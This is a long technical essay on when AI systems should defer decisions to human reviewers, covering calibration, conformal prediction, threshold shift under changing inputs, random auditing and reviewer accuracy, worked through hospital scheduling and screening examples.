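An error in the buffer changes the cost more gradually. Let κ be the critical ratio and q* the best booking. Booking one minute more or less than q* changes the expected cost by (cu + co) × |F(z) − κ|, where F(z) is the chance that the operation has finished by that minute. Adding up all the minutes between q* and the actual booking q gives

excess cost = (cu + co) × |∫ from q* to q of (F(z) − κ) dz|

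Kumar and Mouchtaki use a version of this formula that also averages over the orders a shop might choose from its past data.

Near the best booking, F(z) is almost equal to κ, so an error of a few minutes adds little to the expected cost. The added cost roughly quadruples when the error doubles. For operation B, a buffer 5 minutes too short adds 0.5 to the expected cost of 56, one 10 minutes too short adds 1.9, and one 20 minutes too short adds 7.9.

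Very unequal costs make the buffer more sensitive to error too. With costs of 4 and 1, the hospital should book enough time for 80% of B operations, and if it books enough for only 78%, it loses 0.14 per operation. With costs of 99 and 1, it should cover 99%, and if it covers only 97%, it loses 15, about a hundred times as much for the same error of two percentage points.

### Operation B with the wrong spread

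If the model reports a standard deviation of 10 minutes for operation B instead of 40, the buffer shrinks from 33.7 minutes to 8.4, and the expected cost rises from 56 to about 69.

The system then uses the same wrong figure to decide whether to ask the scheduler. It calculates a residual cost of 14, as for operation A. A check costs 30, so it doesn't ask. With the right standard deviation, it would have asked, and the operation would have cost 30. The total loss is therefore 39. The small buffer accounts for 13 of this and the missed check for the other 26.

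The next table shows what happens to operation B at other reported standard deviations. The true value is always 40.

| Reported standard deviation | Buffer | Cost if nobody can check | Residual cost the system calculates | Cost if the scheduler is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 68.9 | 14 | 68.9 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 61.5 | 28 | 61.5 |
| 30 | 25.2 | 57.3 | 42 | 30 |
| 40 | 33.7 | 56.0 | 56 | 30 |
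| 60 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 84 | 30 |

Without a scheduler, the cost changes slowly, and a reported value of 30 or even 60 is good enough. With a scheduler, the cost jumps at a reported value of about 21.4. Any value above that leads to a check and a cost of 30, while a value just below it leads to no check and a cost of about 61. The estimate can therefore be too low by almost half without doing any harm, but a slightly larger error roughly doubles the cost.

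The opposite mistake, overestimating uncertainty, costs less here. If the model reports a standard deviation of 40 for operation A when the true value is 10, the scheduler checks an operation that would have cost only 14 without a check, and the hospital wastes 16.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration usually means adjusting the system's scores with a curve fitted to labelled cases. If the curve always rises, it changes the scores but keeps their order. Suppose a model reports standard deviations of 2.5 minutes for A and 10 for B, and both are four times too small. Multiplying them by four corrects the buffers and the deferrals.

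If the model reports 10 minutes for both kinds of operation, no curve can separate them. The two kinds are equally common, so the average cost starts at 41.5, the average of 14 for A and 69 for B. Recalibration on past operations would give every operation the pooled distribution, and the scheduler would then check everything, as before, at an average cost of 30. Checking only B would bring the average down to 22, so recalibration recovers 11.5 of the 19.5 lost. Recovering the rest requires a model that can distinguish the two kinds.

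Moving the threshold has the same effect as recalibrating, as long as accuracy never falls when stated confidence rises. If an error is as bad as 10 reviews and the system overstates its confidence by 0.02, the operator can require 0.92 instead of 0.90. If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, the same correction would raise the threshold from 0.99 to 1.01, which no probability can reach. Recalibration can't fix this either, because the system states 100% for every case whose true chance of being correct is above 98%, and no curve can separate cases with the same stated confidence.

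*Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes a family of small language models for making decisions, reports on a model whose confidence had the wrong level but a good order. This model, the largest of three, had a worse ECE than a smaller one but was the best for deferral. When the models abstained on the least confident fifth of a set of hard decisions, their accuracy on the rest was 92.5%, 93.2% and 94.7%, from smallest to largest. A threshold set on labelled cases from the intended task can correct for the largest model's wrong level while keeping its better order.

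If people can review a fixed share of cases, recalibrating the confidence scores with an increasing curve doesn't change which cases they review. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two classes, but it hardly helped in the tests Rabanser and Papernot (2025) report in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of three image classifiers but left them almost as far as before from ranking every right answer above every wrong one. Ensembles of five networks improved the ordering most. Results were similar for a small language model, Gemma 3 4B.

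Some recalibration methods make the ranking of cases worse. Histogram binning gives every case in a wide range of scores the same probability, so a system that can defer only some of them has to choose among them at random.

### Calibration for one decision

A system rarely needs every probability to be right. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines calibration by the decisions it supports. It starts with a set of possible cost tables and the best decision rule for each. A forecaster is decision-calibrated for that set if the average cost calculated from its forecasts equals the actual average cost for every pairing of a table with a rule.

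An operator whose costs are in the set then knows the average cost in advance and cannot lower it by switching to a rule designed for other costs in the set. The hospital did not have this assurance for operation B, where the system calculated an average cost of 14 and the true average was 69.

The usual kinds of calibration suit particular decisions. Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary confidence calibration is exactly what a system needs if all errors cost the same and its only alternative to answering is "I don't know". Confidence calibration is not enough for the screening example, where a miss costs 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. Suppose the system gives equal numbers of "present" and "absent" answers, all with 98.5% confidence, and is right on all of the "present" answers and 97% of the "absent" ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but each "absent" answer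 has an expected cost of 1.5, which is more than the cost of a review.

Calibrating the probabilities of all classes jointly would work for every decision, but the data needed grows exponentially with the number of classes. Far less data is enough if the decision-maker has only a few actions. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm groups cases by the action that the forecasts recommend, compares predicted with observed class frequencies in each group, and shifts the forecasts by the difference. It repeats this for the set of error costs that produces the largest mismatch, until no large mismatch remains.

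They tested it on images of seven skin conditions. When the choice was between treating and not treating, the true cost was generally much higher than the predicted cost before recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards. In another test, with three actions and 500 random cost tables, recalibration reduced the cost of the decisions only slightly. The main benefit was an accurate estimate of the cost, which a deferral rule needs because it compares that estimate with the cost of a review.

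*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that guaranteeing decision calibration for all possible costs is computationally inefficient, even with two actions. The task is easier for an operator with one known set of costs. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove that one test per action is enough. For a system that either acts or defers, average confidence must match the share of correct answers both among the cases it keeps and among the cases it defers. Someone therefore has to label a sample of the kept cases, which reviewers would not otherwise see.

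If the forecasts pass the tests, treating them as true gives the best guaranteed result of any rule that uses only the forecasts. The guarantee covers the worst case consistent with the tests, so a better rule may exist. Suppose an error is as bad as 8 reviews, which puts the threshold at 0.875. Half the kept cases have a stated confidence of 0.90 and are right 85% of the time, and half have 0.95 and are always right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 92.5%, so the system passes. But keeping a case at 0.90 is, on average, as bad as 1.2 reviews, so those cases should go to a person. Only labelled cases at that confidence would reveal this.

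A finer test needs more data, and it can only be so fine. If every case has a different stated probability, each probability can be compared with only one outcome. Bairaktari and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster then looks badly wrong. They fix this by rounding the probabilities before acting on them, so that each rounded value has many outcomes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) instead considers only corrections that follow a curve made of a few rising or falling pieces. A low score on its measure guarantees that no such correction would improve a threshold decision by much.

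### Right on average and wrong for each group

These tests all measure averages, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot use them to promise any individual patient a low expected cost.

Averages can also hide differences between groups that an operator could have found. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to every case in two equally large groups of patients, and is right 98% of the time for one group and 82% for the other. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. If an error costs as much as 8 reviews, the system acts on every case, because the expected cost of an error appears to be 0.8 reviews, less than the cost of one review. Errors actually cost 0.16 reviews per case in the first group and 1.44 in the second, so sending the second group to a person would save an average of 0.22 reviews per case across both groups.

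Perez-Lebel and colleagues calculate limits on this kind of loss from the variance V of the true chances among cases with the same stated confidence. If d is the distance between their average accuracy and the threshold, the loss is at most

(R ÷ 2) × (√(V + d²) − d)

This bound also underlies Scarf's rule, but here it applies to true chances below the threshold instead of minutes of overrun. V is 0.08² and d is 0.025, so the loss can't exceed 0.24 reviews per case, which is close to the actual 0.22. The loss tends to be largest when the average is near the threshold. If an error were only as bad as 2 reviews, the system would be right to act on both groups, and the difference between them would not matter.

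A language model's estimation errors can cancel in this way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's decisions that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on judging toxic comments. If one error is as bad as four reviews, overconfidence of 27 points lets through cases with an expected loss of up to 2.1 reviews.

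When the groups are known, the operator can set a threshold for each. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) compares this with a single threshold for a multilingual text classifier. With a reliability target of 90%, the single threshold exceeded the target in languages with plenty of training data and missed it in harder ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but the share of texts sent to people differed greatly between languages. Setting separate thresholds requires some labelled examples in each language.

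Often nobody knows in advance which groups matter. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, the confidence scores still rank cases in the wrong order. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use labelled data to divide the inputs into regions, then recalibrate within each. Their method improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration, but less than retraining the model's last layer or training a new model on top of it. One of those two methods took about ten million times as much computing as ordinary recalibration.

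The mix of cases matters here too, as it did for the forecaster with the pooled distribution. If the patients for whom the system is 82% accurate come to make up 80% of cases, overall accuracy falls to 85%, below the 87.5% threshold, but the system still acts on every patient.

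## What can protect the threshold when the inputs change?

A threshold set on last year's cases may not suit this year's. To protect against this, an operator can set the threshold from labelled cases by a method that guarantees an error rate, send unfamiliar inputs to a person, or have people check a random sample of the cases that the system decided alone. Each of these protects against some changes but not others.

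### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain its most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

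1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model was badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right class.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than that limit.

Suppose a satellite image classifier scores 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70 on nine labelled images, and the operator accepts an error rate of 10%. Since 10 × 0.9 = 9, the limit is the ninth score, 0.70, and the system keeps every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If a new image has probabilities of 0.84 for forest, 0.11 for pasture and 0.04 for water, the system keeps only forest and can act. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, it keeps both forest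 and pasture and sends the image to a person.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has a one in ten chance of being the highest, and the set misses the right answer only when that happens. The argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so even a poor model's sets include the right answer 90% of the time, but they contain so many answers that they are of little use.

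The argument depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. As *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains, the operator must therefore choose calibration cases whose scores are representative of those that will occur in use.

The 90% is also an average over all cases, including those that go to a person. Suppose half the images are so unclear that the system keeps every class in their prediction sets. Those sets always contain the right answer, so all the errors fall on the other half. If the system acts on that half, it can be wrong 20% of the time without breaking the guarantee. The rate also depends on which images happen to be in the calibration sample. With 500 labelled images, the share of sets that contain the right answer will usually be between 87% and 93%.

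### Limiting the cost of errors

An operator who defers cases usually cares about the cost of errors more than about sets of answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a maximum, B, and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The operator picks the least cautious threshold for which

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average loss on the labelled cases + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

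Here α is the highest acceptable expected loss. The second term treats the next case as if it had the worst possible loss.

In the screening example, a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 5. Suppose the system defers every case whose residual cost is above some limit, and the operator wants errors to cost at most 0.5 per case on average. A deferred case counts as zero, so lowering the limit never increases the loss. With 999 labelled cases, B ÷ (n + 1) is 0.05, and the average loss on those cases must be no more than 0.45. With 99 labelled cases, B ÷ (n + 1) is 0.5, which uses up the whole allowance, so the limit must be low enough to leave no errors among the 99. The guarantee therefore requires more labelled cases when the costs are more unequal.

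Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each polyp's area on average. With 1,000 images for calibration, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

This method can limit the harm from errors, but it can't find the threshold in Chow's rule, which minimises the combined cost of errors and reviews. Each extra deferral adds the cost of a review, so the total cost can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise in this way, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) partly addresses this problem by extending the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those whose result hardly changes when one case is left out.

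### A conformal buffer

Cao (2024), in *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification*, applies the same idea to the newsvendor rule. A model first predicts the quantile at the critical ratio, which is 0.8 for the hospital. The hospital then compares the predictions with the actual durations of operations held out of training. Suppose nine of these operations took −31, −22, −17, −12, −9, −5, 1, 6 and 24 minutes more than predicted. The hospital takes the value in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 6, and adds 6 minutes to every future prediction. A new operation then has at least an 80% chance of finishing in time, and at most 80% plus 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of held-out operations, even if the model is badly wrong.

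This is again an average over all operations. If the model predicts 120 minutes for both A and B operations, the correction will be about 16 minutes, the same as the best shared buffer. That is too long for A and too short for B.

One remedy is to divide each error by the model's estimated standard deviation before sorting, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe for prediction intervals. If the estimates are right, A and B each get the right buffer. Cao instead calculates the correction from the held-out cases most like the new one. Narrowing the selection makes those cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. On hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, this local correction reduced costs by up to 47.3% compared with the benchmark methods. It also has a guarantee for each kind of case, but only if we further assume that the model makes similar errors on similar cases.

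### Two tests of moving a threshold

The guarantees don't cover cases from a different source, so whether a threshold carries over to them has to be tested. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (July 2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with three small language models. They chose thresholds for abstaining so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong.

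With thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, the models declined to answer most of ARC Challenge, a set of easier science questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of them, compared with 69.5% under a threshold set on ARC questions. The other two models answered none. This failure is safe but creates more work for people, who have to handle every question the system declines.

Changing the prompt caused the more dangerous failure. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with their standard prompt and then asked the model to reason step by step. Its error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

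The threshold can also fail when the mix of questions changes. When hard questions went from a third to half of the total, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented this. But when Salem and colleagues compared their own more elaborate version of group thresholds with a single threshold under which the system answered equally few questions, the two protected the groups about equally well. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from answering fewer questions.

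A fairly small number of new labels solves the problem. With 25 labelled ARC questions, Llama-3.1-8B could answer none of the rest itself, because even 25 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 11%. The share it could answer rose to 27.7% with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500.

In the other test, described in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the eight small language models the same and varied only the settings used to run the models. They combined four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision, since operators often lower the precision to save memory. The target was for 90% of the prediction sets to contain the right answer.

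On MMLU-Pro, with the models running at a temperature of 0.5 and the lowest precision, the share was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used one of the other eleven combinations, and 50.8% when it used the worst combination for each model.

In the earlier satellite example, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at a temperature of 0.5. If calibration at a temperature of 1 set the minimum probability at 0.10, the system would keep both forest and pasture at that temperature, but only forest at 0.5. It would then act on an image that it should have sent to a person, although neither the image nor the classifier has changed.

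The effect varied a lot. On a set of common-sense questions, the average share fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%, and on a set of commands for mobile phones it stayed within a few points of the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple order of settings that would let an operator predict how far the share would fall. Their most direct remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. This restored the 90% in nearly every case, but with larger sets, which for a deferral rule would mean more reviews. An operator who controls the settings can avoid those extra reviews by keeping the settings fixed and recalibrating whenever they change.

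### Reweighting old cases

If the inputs have changed in a known way, the operator may be able to reuse the old labels. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019 to weight each calibration case by how much more common its kind has become:

weight = share of such inputs now ÷ share of such inputs before

Suppose B operations increase from 50% to 80% of the hospital's total. Each old B operation gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each old A operation gets 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. With the old shared buffer of 16 minutes, only 71% of operations would finish in time. The weighted records give a buffer of about 27 minutes, which brings the share finishing in time back to 80%. Weighting reduces precision, since 100 weighted records provide about as much information as 74 ordinary ones.

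For complicated inputs such as images or text, nobody knows these shares. An engineer can estimate the weights without labels by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. In Salem and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of ARC questions with the unweighted threshold and 37.8% with weights of this kind. Using 100 labelled questions from the new set worked better than the weights.

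Reweighting assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. If a new surgical technique makes B operations 20 minutes longer, giving old B operations more weight still reflects the old, shorter durations. Reweighting also fails if some new inputs, such as a first heart transplant, have no old counterpart.

### Correcting the threshold after every outcome

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that does not need to know what has changed. Adaptive conformal inference raises or lowers the error rate used to set the threshold after each outcome:

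next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − error)

where error is 1 if the last prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is the size of the step. Each error makes the next threshold more cautious.

Later versions move the threshold itself. If the hospital wants 20% of operations to overrun, it can use

next buffer = current buffer + 5 minutes × (overrun − 0.2)

where overrun is 1 or 0. Each overrun adds 4 minutes to the buffer and each operation that finishes in time removes 1 minute, so the buffer stays level only when one operation in five overruns. If the new technique lengthens every operation by 20 minutes, there are more overruns, and the buffer grows until the balance returns.

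The method's guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T operations,

share that overran − 0.2 = (last buffer − first buffer) ÷ (5 × T)

If the buffer has grown from 34 to 54 minutes over 200 operations, exactly 22% of them overran. The calculation holds for any sequence of durations because it is only arithmetic. As long as the buffer stays within some fixed range, the share of overruns approaches 20% as the number of operations grows.

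However, the guarantee covers only the average over time. The hospital could reach 20% with far too many overruns in January and far too few in February, or with buffers that are always too long for A and too short for B. With a larger step, the buffer adapts faster to change but also fluctuates more.

The method also needs to learn each outcome promptly. Methods of this type typically assume that the true answer arrives at every step (*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, 2026). According to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), late answers can make the threshold overshoot, because the system issues several predictions before the effect of a correction shows. For example, if ten operations overrun before the hospital records any of them, the buffer grows by 40 minutes when 20 might have been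 enough.

Even when outcomes are seen promptly, they may not show how far to trust forecasts. In *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions*, An, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how much stock to order when demand drifts and is fully visible only after each period. Using forecasts at one German drugstore cut the cost from $28,303 to $14,454. At another store in the same chain, the same forecasting procedure raised the cost from $23,460 to $35,600. With a rule that checks the forecasts against demand and drops them when they do badly, the cost was $14,454 at the first store and $23,899 at the second. But using this rule requires knowing how fast demand can drift. An and colleagues prove that if neither the drift nor the accuracy of the forecasts is known, no rule can benefit from good forecasts and still be safe from bad ones.

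### Sending unfamiliar inputs to a person

All the methods so far need outcomes, which arrive too late to help with the first unfamiliar case. A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs only the input. It measures how far the new case is from the training cases, and the system hands every case beyond a set distance to a person, even if the model is confident about it.

The simplest detector uses the distance to the nearest training case. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for measurements that normally rise and fall together. For two measurements x and y, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from its average and with a correlation of ρ, it is

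distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a hospital records height and weight, whose correlation is 0.8. A patient two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1, but a patient two above in height and two below in weight has a distance of 6.3. Neither of the second patient's measurements is remarkable by itself, but the combination is, and training data from ordinary patients probably contains few examples like it. For images and text, engineers usually measure the distance between the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the inputs.

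Distance seems to matter for confidence. In Yax and colleagues' tests, confidence tracked accuracy less closely on unfamiliar questions. Yu and colleagues use a related rule, a support gate, in their system for river temperatures.

To set the limit, an engineer can measure the distances of familiar cases held out from training and defer any case whose distance exceeds their 99th percentile. This is another use of conformal prediction, and it limits false alarms to about 1% of familiar cases. It doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar cases the detector will catch.

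Even 1% can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 cases are unfamiliar and the detector catches 9 of them. It also flags about 100 familiar cases, so only one alarm in twelve is real. Whether this is acceptable depends on the costs. If the system gets half the unfamiliar cases wrong and an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the 109 reviews save errors worth 225 reviews. If an error costs as much as 10 reviews, they save only 45, and the detector costs more than it saves. (This leaves out errors on the familiar cases that it flags, which would make it look somewhat better.)

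Detectors can also miss changes. Some of the satellite-image encoders produce nearly the same outputs under cloud, so a detector that measures distance between those outputs has little to detect. Sometimes the mix of cases changes while each case remains familiar, as when B operations rise to 80% of the total. A detector that checks one case at a time can't detect this, but comparing groups of cases can reveal it. Among 100 operations, the hospital would expect about 50 of type B, give or take 10, so 80 would clearly be a change.

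Inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift. The technique that adds 20 minutes to B operations does not change the patients' records, so a detector that reads only those records raises the same alarms with or without it. The durations do show the change. If the hospital still books 171 minutes, it will see about 11 overruns in 50 B operations instead of the expected 5. Chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time. Such a detector also misses changes to a model's settings, such as those that Doula and Mühlhäuser tested, because the questions stay the same.

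### The errors that nobody sees

The hospital learns how long every operation took, whether the AI system or a person chose the booking. Many systems lack this feedback. If a screening system answers "absent" and nobody examines the patient, a miss may stay hidden for years. The system's operator then learns the right answer only for cases that went to a person.

If people check only the cases sent to reviewers, a serious failure can go unnoticed. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a week. It sends 200 to reviewers, who find that it would have been wrong on 60. It decides the other 800 alone and makes 16 errors. Then the inputs change, and it makes 80 errors on the 800. If the reviewed cases are no harder than before, the reviewers still find 60 errors, so the operator sees the same figures as the week before.

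Recalibrating on the reviewed cases would not help, because the system picked them for being doubtful. Their 30% error rate is far above the rate for the other cases, and it does not directly measure how often the system is wrong when it is confident. Adaptive conformal inference has the same problem if it counts only reviewed cases.

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study the extreme version, where the system learns the right answer only if it asks for it instead of acting. Their system asks at random. In a stream of T cases, it asks about each one with a probability of 1 ÷ ∛T, which is 10% for a thousand cases and 1% for a million. After each answer, it works out how well every possible threshold would have done and favours those that would have done well.

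The expected share of cases whose set contains the right answer then falls short of the chosen level by an amount that also shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ ∛T, even if the data change in the worst possible way. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, against such data, no way of choosing which cases to ask about improves on asking at a fixed random rate. In practice, the changes may follow patterns that a more selective method could exploit.

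### Auditing confident cases at random

An operator can combine random checks with ordinary deferral. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have a person review every case whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share of the cases above it. Their aim is to keep the share of all errors that escape review near a target α. They change the threshold only when a review finds an error:

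next threshold = current threshold + η × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

where π is the probability with which the case was due for review and η is the step size.

Suppose the target is 10%, the step is 0.01, and reviewers check a random 5% of the confident cases. An error in a case below the threshold, where π is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.001. An error found by a random check, where π is 0.05, raises it by 0.17. The second change is much larger because reviewers find only about one in twenty of the errors in confident cases, so each one they find counts for about twenty.

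The guarantee needs no assumption about the inputs or the quality of the confidence scores. The expected share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most

(1 ÷ η + 1 ÷ share of confident cases checked) ÷ expected number of errors

In the example this is 120 divided by the number of errors, so it takes 2,400 errors to get within five percentage points. A system that is rarely wrong would take a long time to make that many. For such systems, Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that limits escaped errors as a share of all cases instead.

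The guarantee holds even when confidence scores are poor, but people must review more cases. If confidence has no relation to correctness, catching 90% of the errors means reviewing about 90% of the cases, while good scores allow far fewer reviews. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged whether other models had complied with harmful requests, and the confidence score was how consistently it gave the same judgment over eight attempts. The share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target on one set of requests. On another set, which included disguises designed to fool automatic judges, two of the three methods tested slightly exceeded the target.

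### How many cases to audit

Random audits can also test whether the system's confident decisions are accurate enough to leave unreviewed. Suppose avoiding one error is worth 100 reviews, so the system should act alone only if its error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n random audits would be 0.99 to the power n, which is 0.049 for 300 audits. So if the operator finds no errors in 300 audits, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The exact minimum number of audits is 299, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the error rate to be ruled out.

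| Cost of an error, in reviews | Error rate to rule out | Audits needed if none finds an error | If one does | If two do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A system needs to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, 299 audits will find at least one error 78% of the time. An operator who expects this should plan for a larger sample from the start.

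The operator must also fix the number of audits in advance. An operator who finds an error in the first 299 and keeps adding cases until the results look good will pass too many bad systems. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) warns that guarantees for a fixed sample may not hold when the results decide when to stop. It instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that stay valid however often someone checks them.

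The auditor's accuracy also matters. Both *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* and Gibbs and colleagues assume the expert is always right, and both list this as a limitation. If auditors overlook half the errors, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and ruling out the 1% rate takes 598 audits with no errors found instead of 299.

An audit also gives only the average risk across the confident cases, and those just above the threshold are normally riskier than the rest. Auditing some extra cases there is therefore worthwhile, provided the operator counts them separately or adjusts for their higher chance of selection.

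The result also goes out of date when the inputs change, so audits have to continue for as long as the system runs. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases a day on its own and people audit 10 of them. If its error rate jumps to 5%, the auditors will need about 20 audits to find the first error. That takes two days, and by then the system will have made about 100 errors. If the new inputs look different from the old ones, a detector could stop many of those errors on the first day.

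## What is a human review worth?

So far, the scheduler's check has removed all uncertainty about how long an operation will take. Suppose it only halves operation B's standard deviation, from 40 minutes to 20, because nobody can foresee how much a patient will bleed. With the best buffer, the residual cost falls from 56 to 28. The check saves 28 but costs 30, so the hospital should no longer pay for it. A check that costs 30 is worthwhile only if it brings the standard deviation below about 18.6 minutes.

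For a system that gives right or wrong answers, let d be the share of cases that it defers, m its own accuracy on those cases, and h the reviewer's accuracy on the same cases. Deferral leaves the other cases unchanged, so it changes overall accuracy by

d × (h − m)

Deferral raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the deferred cases. Suppose a system defers 200 of 1,000 cases and would have been right on 140 of those 200, or 70%. A reviewer who gets 80% of the 200 right adds 20 correct answers, while one who gets 60% right loses 20. The reviewer's accuracy on the other 800 cases doesn't affect the result.

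*System Switch* (2026) tested deferral with a second AI model in place of the person. Small models chose commands in a video game and passed their least confident decisions to a larger reasoning model, which alone was right on 69% of the 600 test questions. The best small model was right on 86%, and deferring to the larger model never raised its accuracy. Deferring its least confident decisions still gave better results than deferring random ones, so beating random deferral does not show that deferral helps. Another small model, whose confidence scores were informative, reached 82% by deferring half its decisions.

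### The reviewer's own errors

To allow for an imperfect reviewer, we add the expected cost of the reviewer's errors, e(x), to Chow's rule:

defer if r(x) > cr + e(x), and otherwise act

If every error costs ce, the system is right with probability p and the reviewer with probability h, this becomes

h − p > cr ÷ ce

If an error costs as much as 10 reviews, a review is worth its cost only when the reviewer is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the system to be right about the case. With a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the system should therefore act alone when it is at least 75% likely to be right. With a perfect reviewer, that threshold would be 90%.

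Reviewer errors have a larger effect in the screening example, where a miss costs 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the cases with the condition and raise a false alarm on 5% of the rest. The full expected cost of a review is then

1 + p × 0.1 × 50 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 + 4.75 × p

where p is the probability of the condition. The range in which the system should defer shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to about 0.03–0.38. At a probability of 0.5, answering "present" costs 2.5 on average and a review costs 3.6. If a reviewer did answer "absent" in such a case, the chance of the condition would still be about 9.5%, and "present" would still be the slightly cheaper answer. The review could not usefully change the decision.

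These thresholds assume that the reviewer's answer replaces the system's estimate, which can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model and the expert have access to different features of a case, and each alone is right half the time. Dividing the cases between them cannot improve on that accuracy, but a predictor that uses both features does. In an extreme version, a treatment works if the patient has exactly one of two traits and fails otherwise. If the model has data on one trait and the doctor can observe the other, combining their information can always give the right answer.

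### Deferred cases are not ordinary cases

An operator who tests reviewers on ordinary cases may overestimate their accuracy on deferred cases, because images that confuse a model often confuse people too. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of clear images and 65% of blurred ones. If a tenth of all images are blurred, the reviewer's overall accuracy is 92%. But if four-fifths of the deferred images are blurred, the reviewer is right on only 71% of the deferred images.

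Overall accuracy can also make reviewers look less useful than they are. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes a cancer detection experiment in which 53% of novices' first answers were right, while the AI system was right on 12 of 15 cases. Yet more than half of the novices correctly judged two of the three cases that the system got wrong. Three errors are too few to establish much, and a real system would have to identify such cases before it could hand them to a person.

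Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see, which can affect their judgement. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class.

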